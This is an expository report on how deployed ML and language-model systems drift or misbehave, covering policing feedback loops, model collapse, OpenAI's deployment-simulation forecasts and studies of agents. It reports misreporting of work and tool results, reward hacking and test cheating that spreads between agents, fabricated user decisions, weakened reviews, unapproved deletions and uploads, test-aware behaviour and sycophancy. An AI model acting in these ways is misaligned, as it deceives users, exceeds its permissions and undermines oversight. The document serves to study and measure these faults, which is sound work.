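A system can also distort its data by determining where people look. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated how PredPol, a commercial program that predicts where crime will occur, would direct police to drug crime in Oakland, California. In the simulation, the program kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved far from estimates of drug use based on public health data.

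Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used a simple model to explain how such loops arise. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, coloured according to which of two areas the crime happened in. Each day a ball is drawn at random, and the only officer goes to the area with that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour is added to the urn, but crimes in the other area go unrecorded.

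If the areas have equal crime rates, the split of patrols settles at a level that depends on the starting records and on luck. If a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, all patrols eventually go to the second, although a fair split would give it 52%. But if each area starts with 100 recorded crimes, it would typically take trillions of recorded crimes for the second to get 90% of the patrols. A program that discards old records can end up sending all patrols to one area much sooner. When Ensign and colleagues ran the urn with data from two areas of Oakland for 1,000 days, with each record having a 1% chance of disappearing each day, all patrols ended up going to one area, which should have had 56.7% of them.

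Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they enter the records no matter where police patrol. If reported crimes count as much as those officers discover, and residents in both areas report at the true rate, the busier Oakland area gets about 60% of patrols under the researchers' formula. That is much closer to 56.7%, but real reporting rates vary by area and type of crime.

The team's remedy is to filter the data. If an area gets 90% of the patrols, the police leave 90% of the crimes officers discover there out of the data, and if it gets 10%, they leave out 10%. In simulations of PredPol itself, patrol shares varied widely from run to run without filtering but stayed around the right level with it.

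All of these results come from simulations. The urn model also keeps crime rates fixed, whereas real patrols may deter crime. Deterrence would leave fewer crimes to find in the more heavily patrolled area, which would counteract the feedback loop. The simulations show that the records can skew the program's predictions even when officers find crimes at the true rate, but they don't show how much this has happened in any city.

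### How strong is the effect in the field?

Field studies have measured how much a system's output changes behaviour (e in the one-line example), and their results vary widely. For *An engine not a camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt gave more than 80 people a browser extension that sometimes rearranged their search results at random. Over five months and about 57,000 searches, moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. A search engine that treated clicks purely as a measure of quality would therefore partly be measuring its own ranking. The experiment did not test whether repeated retraining makes this worse.

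In Wisconsin's schools, by contrast, predictions may have had little effect on outcomes. The state predicts which pupils are at risk of not finishing high school on time, so that schools can help them. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined nearly a decade of data and compared pupils just on either side of the cut-off for the high-risk label. The label may have raised the chance of graduating on time by 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2% to 12%, so it may have had no effect. The predictions were good. About 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those labelled high-risk. Such a weak effect would barely affect the accuracy of later models, but it is disappointing for a programme meant to help more pupils graduate on time. The researchers suggest that schools may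 have lacked the guidance and resources to act on the warnings.

Hospital alerts can have a stronger effect. At Stanford, the alert routine lowered the combined risk of emergencies by about ten percentage points for patients near the threshold, so a model retrained on those patients' records would learn from outcomes that the alerts had helped to change. Scotland's health service has had to consider this problem with a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that general practitioners could already see the third version's scores, and might act on them, while the fourth was in development. The fourth version's data may therefore lack some admissions that the third helped to prevent.

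### Training on generated text

Developers create a similar loop when they train language models on text that earlier models wrote, and this may have helped to spread ChatGPT's goblins. Repeating the process many times can cause model collapse, in which each generation of models loses more of the variety and accuracy of the original data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable if models train only on generated data, but researchers disagree about whether keeping human data prevents it. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) argues that error grows without limit when generated data replace the old data, but not when generated data are added to the old data. It quotes the opposing view that collapse "generally persists even when mixing real and synthetic data".

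A toy calculation shows that the two sides are partly making different comparisons. Suppose each generation estimates an average, and the error from one batch of data has a variance of 1. If every generation sees only its predecessor's output, the variance reaches 100 after 100 generations. If it sees the original batch and everything generated since, the variance stays below 1.65. But 100 batches of human data would reduce it to 0.01. Keeping the old data prevents runaway error in this example, but generated data is still not as good as new human data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise reports that models trained on such a mixture end up worse than models trained purely on real data. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse for sufficiently well-behaved models, but that some models collapse severely anyway.

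## How often do language models and agents depart from what they are asked to do?

Most of the misbehaviour by language models described so far appeared in experiments designed to bring it out. Measuring how often models misbehave in ordinary use requires a representative sample of real conversations, which usually only the companies that run the models have. OpenAI published a study based on such a sample in June 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tried to forecast how often each of four new releases in the GPT-5 series would misbehave.

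### Faults per 100,000 answers

The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty. A language model graded one answer from each conversation. The table shows some of the rates for GPT-5.4, along with the previous model's rates and the team's forecasts, all per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, found | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, found |
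|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting something as true when the model's own reasoning indicates it is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have finished work it had not done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
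| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The 20 rates for GPT-5.4 add up to about 1,444 per 100,000, so at most about 1.4% of answers had any of these faults, and fewer if some answers had several. This does not include honest mistakes. The sample left out business accounts, OpenAI's coding agent, conversations with attached files and users who do not let OpenAI use their data. The grader could detect some forms of deception only from the model's written reasoning, so it will have missed cases that the reasoning did not reveal.

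In the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour also varied more from week to week under the same model than it changed from one model to the next. OpenAI updated its standing instructions to the models during those months, which may explain part of this variation.

### Replaying old conversations

Williams and colleagues made their forecasts by a method they call deployment simulation:

1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
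2. The new model, which the public cannot use yet, writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit searches these answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A grader checks the answers for each listed kind. The share of answers with a given fault is the forecast for that fault.
5. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the two rates.

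The simulation uses the last model's users as a stand-in for the next model's users. OpenAI's existing tests used past requests chosen because they had led models to misbehave. The team compared the two on disallowed content whose real rate had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the existing tests in 7 of 13 (54%). With the dishonesty categories included, the simulation was right 84% of the time. For changes of any size in disallowed content, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing tests in 16.

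The forecast rates were also fairly close to the actual rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a fault that occurs 10 times in 100,000, a typical forecast would therefore be about 7 or 15 times in 100,000.

For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay where it had been under GPT-5.2 worked about as well as the simulation. This no-change forecast was closer in 9 of the 20 categories, and slightly better on average by the score the team had chosen in advance. The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a no-change forecast is bound to be wrong about those categories, and nobody knows before a release which ones they will be. The simulation is most useful when a problem is about to get much worse. For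 example, it correctly predicted that false claims about tools would triple.

(The team filed its first forecasts before the release of GPT-5.4 and revised them afterwards, once it had made the simulation more realistic. Nobody on the team had yet looked at the real results.)

### Calculator hacking

The largest error concerned a behavior that first appeared in GPT-5.1, in which the model used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched the web. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking. The answer may well be correct, so a user would have little reason to complain or even notice.

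Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT over the period. Their audit detected it in a simulated release of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have caught it before the real release. This is encouraging, but it is only one fairly common fault, and the team already knew about it. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher, while assuming no change would have been off by a factor of only three.

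To find the cause of such errors, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on real conversations that people had had with GPT-5.4. The largest errors remained, so changes in users' requests could not explain them. These errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the live product, including the software that ran the model. The team estimates that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Similarly, in hospitals, a live data feed did more harm to a model than the passing of a year.

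### Models can tell a test from real use

Williams and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Across six groups of tests, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It seems to have relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Most of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

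A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works. In 27% of cases in a set of tests for scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers do not share), GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations and never in the mathematics and programming tests.

A test that the model can recognise as a test is a kind of distribution shift. The model might behave better when the input suggests that an overseer will read the result, which would make the score too optimistic. The artificial situation could also provoke faults that users rarely meet. The score alone can't show which has happened, which is a good reason to prefer replayed conversations for estimating rates.

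### How many answers does it take to see a rare fault?

If a fault occurs in a share p of answers, the chance that n independent answers contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one case needs to bring that down to 5%:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

Calculator hacking occurs in about 35 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 answers. At that rate, a developer would need to check about 8,500 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A test of 1,000 answers would miss the fault 70% of the time, and finding no cases would rule out only rates above roughly 300 per 100,000, more than eight times the real one.

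A tester needs far more answers to measure the rate than to see one case. Estimating it to within about 20% takes around 96 cases, which at this rate would require some 270,000 answers. Few people could write that many test questions, but a company with enough computing power can replay that many conversations.

OpenAI does not expect replaying to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. If a service held 100 million conversations a day, that fault would still occur about ten times daily. Developers need other methods to find these faults, such as searching for the conditions that produce them.

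### Small risks over many steps

An agent may take hundreds of steps on one task, and any of them can go wrong. If each step independently has a probability p of a fault, the probability of at least one fault in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Risk per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |

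If errors are independent, an agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in a run of 1,000 steps. To keep that chance down to 5%, the error rate would have to be about one in 19,500 steps. The task may still succeed after a mistake, because the agent or its user may notice and correct it.

The calculation assumes that faults are independent, and real faults seldom are. At 0.1% per step, a run of 1,000 steps has one fault on average. The chance that a run contains at least one fault would be 100% if every run had exactly one, but 0.1% if one run in 1,000 went wrong at every step and the rest had no faults. A more plausible case is that one task in ten contains a conflict that raises the risk to 1% per step, and the other nine carry no risk. The average is still 0.1% per step, but only about 10% of runs contain a fault, and those runs contain ten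 each on average.

Faults in real coding work seem to cluster. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) examined 8,600 coding-agent sessions, drawn from a public collection, SWE-chat, and from Transluce's own work. Language models judged each session, with a second model challenging every case that the first rated severe. In 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions, the agent severely misrepresented its success, and in 1.9% it severely weakened a review or check without the user's permission.

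In one case of overselling, an agent's tool for collecting the user's decisions returned nothing sixteen times. The agent made up the decisions, saved them as the user's own and listed them in a summary, which confused the user.

A single user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened review, possibly because that user's sessions had explicit review rules to break. A few more or fewer users of that kind could therefore change the 1.9% rate a lot. The rate is also too low for projects that use reviews, because the denominator includes sessions without any review, which could not contain this fault. These rates are per session, and a session can contain many answers, so comparing them with ChatGPT's 259 per 100,000 would not show that coding agents are several times less honest.

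### Can anyone forecast how agents will behave?

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with several OpenAI models to forecast how often misaligned behavior would occur in real use. On average, the forecasts were within a factor of about three of the real rates, which is surprisingly good for data that old.

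For six faults that the researchers connect with agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished work, the errors in the estimates were about 37 times larger than for the rest. That is hard to reconcile with an overall average error of three unless the two figures use different kinds of average, so it is safer to read the 37 as "far larger" than as a precise ratio. Two-thirds of the WildChat sample had no more than two messages from the user, and hardly any of it resembled an agent's work. Even the real rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT rather than from OpenAI's coding agent, so the study may understate the problem.

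OpenAI has more suitable data, but replaying an agent's work is difficult because the files and websites it acted on have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of agents that OpenAI's staff had used. Without further information, the second model imitated the tools poorly, and a model that compared real and simulated work mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model also had the original files, past tool responses and read-only access to online services.

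The team used this method to forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but did not compare the forecast with GPT-5.5's later behavior. Work that looks realistic is a good sign, but only such a comparison can show that the rates are right.

### Cheating when the task is hard

The highest rates come from tests in which honest work is difficult or cannot succeed. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects several examples. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of programming tasks. In an earlier METR test, a model cheated 80% of the time, and asking it not to cheat made no difference.

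The software company Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a standard programming test. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful solutions as known answers that the agent had found instead of working out. A programmer at work might reasonably look up a known fix, so this result casts more doubt on the test scores than on the agent's behaviour in a job.

More capable models do not consistently cheat more. Rogero cites three studies. In two of them, more capable models generally cheated more, with exceptions for GPT models in one and Claude models in the other. In the third, more capable models cheated less.

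Pressure to finish a task can also lead agents to break rules. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) tested agents on three tasks where they had to either break a documented rule or stop without carrying out the user's instruction. Three openly available models broke the rule in 38.9% of runs. When the researchers added a set-up that pushed agents to keep going, the rate for those models rose to 68.8%, and the rate for a commercial model rose from zero to 27.1%. Developers encourage this persistence because it helps agents complete long tasks.

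In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which tested persistent agents on office work, almost all rule violations came after the rule had appeared in the agent's own results. In most of the runs that the researchers judged, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. Its final report often left the violation out.

None of these percentages applies to all of an agent's work. If one real task in a hundred conflicted with a rule, an agent that broke the rule in 68.8% of those tasks would do so in about 0.7% of all tasks. The most important missing number is probably how often such conflicts arise in real work.

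### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's output, which can eliminate their independence. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test, which every correct solution failed. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test.

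Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The table brings together results from several of them.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| Honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected all but one of 172 | 34% |

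If each agent in a hypothetical team of 16 has a 7% chance of cheating and they all work separately, about one cheats on average. If they work together and 94% of the others copy the first accepted cheat, the average rises to about ten. The chance that at least one agent cheats is 69% in both cases, so a manager who checks only whether any cheating occurs would not see the difference.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, but agents could also start cheating without a planted example. In teams whose instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any other agent's work. The sentence had a similar effect on agents working alone. Some agents seem to have taken this description of the grading as permission to cheat.

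Seeing an accepted cheat also affected later work. On a new problem, where they could not see teammates' work, 70% of these agents cheated again, compared with 32% of agents who had seen no cheat before the first problem. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect depended on being able to see the earlier conversation.

In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and nothing was labelled "accepted". After one cheat was planted, 11% of agents cheated in the next round and 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Those neighbours were not assigned at random, so the experiments that changed only the record are better evidence of cause. On the networks' second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

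Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments. When shown a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so it would be rash to rank companies on these results. The experiments do show that how often a model cheats when working alone can be a very poor guide to how often it cheats in a team. All of the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and the experiments didn't measure how often working teams of agents meet a test that only cheating can pass.

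### Do agents drift on long tasks?

An agent's own history can influence what it does next, because the model rereads that history before each step. *Technical Report* (2025) measured goal drift, an agent's tendency to stray from the goal in its instructions, over more than 100,000 tokens (the pieces of words that language models process). All the agents it tested drifted to some extent.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. Each managed an imaginary fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages urged it to favour the environment. The researchers measured drift as

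0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that do not) ÷ total budget

If the agent has invested the whole budget, this measure is the share in the wrong stocks. The older GPT-4o-mini drifted, while the seven newer models stayed at or very near zero for all 30 steps.

The newer models did worse when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Two of them generally drifted further from the goal. Others seemed to identify the right goal but did not fully return to it, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently did. Across all the experiments, only GPT-5.1 reliably kept to its goal. Results varied a lot between runs of the same model, and there were only ten runs in each setting. Thirty steps is also short for current agents, which can work for a day or more, so the good result for newer models may not extend to tasks that long.

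*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a less scripted case, in which a Claude agent ran a real office vending business for three weeks. Customers kept persuading it to cut prices and give things away, until it had set prices to zero, bought a live fish and gone broke. No single exchange would have looked as if the agent was abandoning its goal of making a profit.

As a conversation gets longer, a language model can start breaking some rules while still following others. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave models a list of formatting rules at the start of a technical task. One model, Mistral Large 3, obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16. It included a required reference number every time, so someone who checked only for the number would have missed the violations.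 Another model hardly broke any rules at any length. Gamage did not test whether models also become less likely to obey bans with serious consequences.

A model can also lose a rule when a conversation grows too long for it to handle, because the software around it replaces the older part with a summary that may omit the rule. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested this with seven models and nine rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke the rule while it was in view. After a summary, the models broke it in 30% of cases, ranging from 0% for one model to 59% for two others. In 81 of these summaries examined more closely, the models never broke the rule when the summary kept it, but broke it 40% of the time when the summary left it out.

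When the models were never given the rule, they took the action it would have forbidden 47% of the time, since emailing a contract to a lawyer is normally helpful. An agent that seems to abandon its instructions may therefore no longer have them. Rules that match a model's general training, such as not revealing a customer's personal data, were affected much less than rules particular to one company. Chen made the summaries very short, which makes losing instructions more likely.

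Agents can also lose users' passing instructions when their context is summarized. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and to do nothing until told. The agent complied at first, but after a summary omitted the instruction, it deleted ten emails without approval. In one set of tests on programming work, at most 28.6% of such instructions remained in the summary.

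### Reports without a denominator

Collections of incidents are far easier to find than measured rates. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 reports that users of AI agents posted publicly on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model sorted the reports by type and severity, but nobody verified the events. About 43% of the reports involve overeagerness, 17% destructive actions and 6% reward hacking. The model rated the damage negligible in 40.7% of reports and severe in 3.4% (121 cases).

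These are shares of reports, and nobody knows how many agent sessions the reports came from. The reports probably cover only a tiny fraction of the cases that occur. If 1.8% of all coding sessions contained severe overselling, as in Transluce's sample, about 6,700 sessions would produce 121 cases, and people run far more sessions than that. This comparison is rough because the two projects define "severe" differently. A rise in reports would also be hard to interpret, because more people now use agents.

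Users can report only what they notice. Sheahan (2026) found in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models, but users appeared unable to notice some of the faults. A collection of complaints would probably include almost no calculator hacking, whereas users are sure to report deleted folders.

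The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, covers many more kinds of system but has the same limitation. Its records are not included in the 3,607 reports. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, and 25 of them involved both overstepping its task and deception. METR was looking for deliberate misconduct and left out ordinary mistakes, so these figures don't show what share of all agent failures involve deception.

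AI companies can see incidents that users would not. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour found in training or testing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). In one, an agent put files on the internet without asking, so that it would have a web page to cite. Two months earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests.

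Developers who read about these six cases can test for the same behaviour. But readers can't calculate a rate from them, or from the failures that Raji and colleagues collected, and OpenAI chose which cases to publish. OpenAI could supply the denominator, which its users can't, by counting the training and test runs in which it looked for such behaviour.

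## Can operators notice and correct a departure?

The departures described above may matter little if operators notice and correct them quickly. The harm a fault does depends on how long it lasts as well as how often it occurs, so a fault that spoils 1% of answers for a day does less damage than one that spoils 0.1% for a month. But correction works only if operators measure something that changes when the system strays, and if their repairs don't cause new problems.

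### What operators can watch

Operators can monitor outcomes, inputs and the model's own outputs. Only outcomes show directly whether the predictions were right, and they often come late. Leest and colleagues cite fraud, which may be discovered only when a customer reports it, and loan default, which takes months. In their music-streaming data, the model scores subscriptions a week before they expire, and a customer counts as lost after 30 days without renewing, so each outcome arrives 37 days after the prediction.

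Operators then have to wait for enough outcomes. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 87%, and 100 outcomes come in each week. One week's results have a margin of error of about six points, and reducing that to three points takes about 400 outcomes, or four weeks. With the 37-day delay, the operators would rely on the worse model for about nine weeks before they had reasonable evidence of the drop.

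Operators never see some of the outcomes they would need to check an algorithm's predictions. A bank doesn't find out whether the people it turned down would have repaid. And if a hospital's alerts prevent the crises they predict, the alerts look wrong in the records.

For these reasons, operators often watch the inputs and outputs instead. Naveed and colleagues describe changes in either as stand-ins for missing outcomes. Leest and colleagues note that such measures correlate only weakly with actual drops in performance.

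### Why input alarms mislead

Suppose an operator tests 50 inputs every day for signs of change, at the 1% level. Each test then has a 1% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.40

The operator would have a false alarm on about 144 days a year. Real inputs tend to move together, which bunches the false alarms into fewer days, but the average stays at half an alarm a day. Testing each input at the 0.02% level would cut the daily chance of a false alarm to about 1%, but would miss more real changes.

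Many of the real changes are harmless too. A larger sample makes it easier to detect small changes, but it doesn't help identify the ones that matter. If a service compares two samples of a million customers, whose ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, the test will almost certainly detect a shift of a tenth of a year in average age. That shift would make hardly any model less accurate.

A harmful concept shift may leave the inputs unchanged, as it did when the streaming service in the earlier example let customers pause their payments. The outputs would not have changed either, because a fixed model gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The operator's monitoring would not have shown the shift until the outcomes came in.

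### An alarm for harmful shifts

A better alarm would ignore harmless changes and still work without outcome data. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M). It uses underspecification. Models that fit the same training data equally well mostly agree on familiar cases. If they disagree much more on new ones, the training data do not determine the right answers, and the deployed model may be getting them wrong.

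The method has three steps:

1. The developers train a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each case instead of a single score. The average over that range determines the official answer.
2. They take a batch of familiar inputs that the network did not train on and draw 5,000 alternative sets of answers from the range. For each set they calculate the share of answers that differ from the official ones, and they keep the largest share. Repeating this for 1,000 batches shows how much disagreement is normal.
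3. In use, the operators do the same with a batch of new inputs. They raise an alarm if the largest disagreement reaches a level that only 10% of the familiar batches reached.

For example, if the largest disagreement was below 24% in 900 of the 1,000 familiar batches, a new batch that reached 30% would set off the alarm. The third step needs no outcomes or training data, which is useful when the training data are private medical records.

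Nguyen and colleagues prove two guarantees for an idealised version of the method, which makes yes-or-no predictions and searches every rule that fits the training cases well enough. Without a harmful shift, the chance of an alarm is at most the chosen level, here 10%, plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. With a harmful shift, the alarm very probably goes off if the batch is large enough. Other things being equal, the batch size needed is proportional to

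1 ÷ (ξ − 2ε)²

Here ε is the deployed model's error rate on familiar cases, and ξ is the largest rise in disagreement between the deployed model and any of the other rules. If ξ is 0.3, a model with a 10% error rate needs a batch four times as large as a model with a 5% error rate.

Both guarantees assume that the right answer for a given input has not changed, which excludes concept shift. They also depend on the paper's definition of harm, under which a shift is harmful if at least one well-fitting rule disagrees with the deployed model more than before. If the correct rule is among those considered, a loss of accuracy always increases disagreement with at least one rule. But disagreement can also increase when the deployed model is still right and the other rules are wrong.

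The paper gives a condition under which harm by this definition coincides with a real loss of accuracy. Disagreement must rise by at least twice the total variation distance between the old and new cases, plus an allowance for error. But disagreement between two fixed rules, like an error rate, can rise by at most the distance itself, so no real shift can meet the condition. The guarantee against false alarms therefore does not cover every shift that leaves accuracy intact.

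The idealised method can also miss a harmful shift. If the well-fitting rules already disagree a lot on familiar cases, their disagreement on new ones may not exceed the old maximum. The alarm then goes off about as rarely as it would by chance, however many cases the operators collect. A more accurate model makes such a miss less likely.

In experiments on three datasets where accuracy was known to fall, larger batches made a big difference to how often the alarm went off, as the table shows.

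| New cases | Batches of 10 | Batches of 50 | Batches of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients from other hospitals | 38% | 69% | 99% |
| New photographs of familiar kinds of object | 40% | 74% | 99% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 89% | 99% | 100% |

An older method called Detectron did about as well with batches of 50, but it needs the training data and has to train more models while the system is in use.

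These figures are probably better than an operator would get. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment until they had ten runs in which the false alarm rate on familiar cases stayed below 10%, and counted only those. An operator could make the same check before switching the alarm on. But the team also chose the method's settings partly by how well it detected the declines used in the experiment, and an operator can't do that for a decline that hasn't happened yet.

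The team also tried D3M on records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals, with a model that predicts death within 14 days. The model, trained on data from before 2018, lost little or no accuracy over the following years, and D3M raised few alarms. D3M therefore mostly avoided false alarms, but this test couldn't show whether it would detect a real decline. To create a decline, the researchers trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added patients over 85 to the test data. D3M detected the decline, as did all the simpler methods.

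### Rehearsing a fault on old cases

Operators can't tell from a D3M alarm how much accuracy the model has lost or what to repair. Leest and colleagues developed a method, counterfactual model testing, that addresses both questions by reproducing recent changes on old cases with known outcomes.

Suppose a fault leaves the age blank for 60% of recent customers, and the software fills each gap with 33. The testers take past customers and replace the age of a random 60% with 33. They then weight these customers so that their mix of countries and listening activity, which the fault did not affect, matches that of recent customers. They run the model on the altered records to estimate its current performance, then run it again with the ages restored to see roughly how much fixing the fault would improve it.

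On 12 public datasets with missing values, the method's estimates of the F1 score were off by 0.026 on average. Assuming that nothing had changed gave an average error of 0.048, and weighting alone gave 0.040. On a set of loan records with missing values, however, assuming no change was slightly more accurate than the method.

Leest and colleagues also followed the streaming model through 12 weeks with five simulated faults. An operator who repaired the largest visible fault first would have chosen badly. In week 6, a link to the customer profiles failed for many customers, but repairing it would have gained little, and a less obvious fault in the payment records mattered more. In week 12, updating an outdated activity record would have lowered the F1 score.

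The method missed the sharpest decline, in week 8, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled. The simulated faults had not caused it, and its cause is unknown. In this case, a statistical test identified which of the monitored data preparation steps had changed. In the main experiments, the researchers gave the method information about which faults were present. The estimates got worse when they withheld some of that information in a further experiment. In practice, operators would often lack some of it.

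Operators learn more from counterfactual testing than from D3M, but they have to keep old cases with known outcomes and detailed records of how the software prepared each input. Both methods depend on people's real circumstances still leading to the same outcomes as before. Neither would have detected the change when customers began to pause their payments. To detect that, operators need recent outcomes for at least a sample of cases.

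### When the monitor uses the same proxy

Even with prompt and complete outcome data, operators would not detect a specification error, such as the health tool's use of cost in place of need. This kind of monitoring measures U(Q) rather than V(Q), which is what the people affected care about.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

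Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, which answers they preferred and how much they used the model. These users seemed to like it. But the company had trained the model partly to earn high user ratings, so a model that had learned to flatter users would do well in both training and the trial. The company's other tests of behaviour also looked good, but none measured sycophancy.

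The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who were not using a score and said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released the update anyway because the results from users were good, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to block releases over such concerns even when the measurements look good.

OpenAI began the release on a Thursday and recognised the problem by Sunday. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, began restoring the old version on Monday and finished about a day later. The episode lasted about five days, which supports the reply that somebody will notice. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Many of them could recognise flattery, but few could have recognised calculator hacking or a risk score that underestimated how ill Black patients were.

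### When to retrain

Once operators know that a model has got worse, the usual remedy is to retrain it on newer cases. This makes sense after a concept shift. If an outcome has only become rarer, it may be enough to recalibrate the model, which adjusts its predicted probabilities without changing how it ranks cases.

If a fault in the data caused the problem, the operators should repair the data rather than retrain the model on it. A streaming model retrained while active customers were wrongly recorded as inactive would learn to give inactivity little weight. It would then make new errors as soon as somebody corrected the records.

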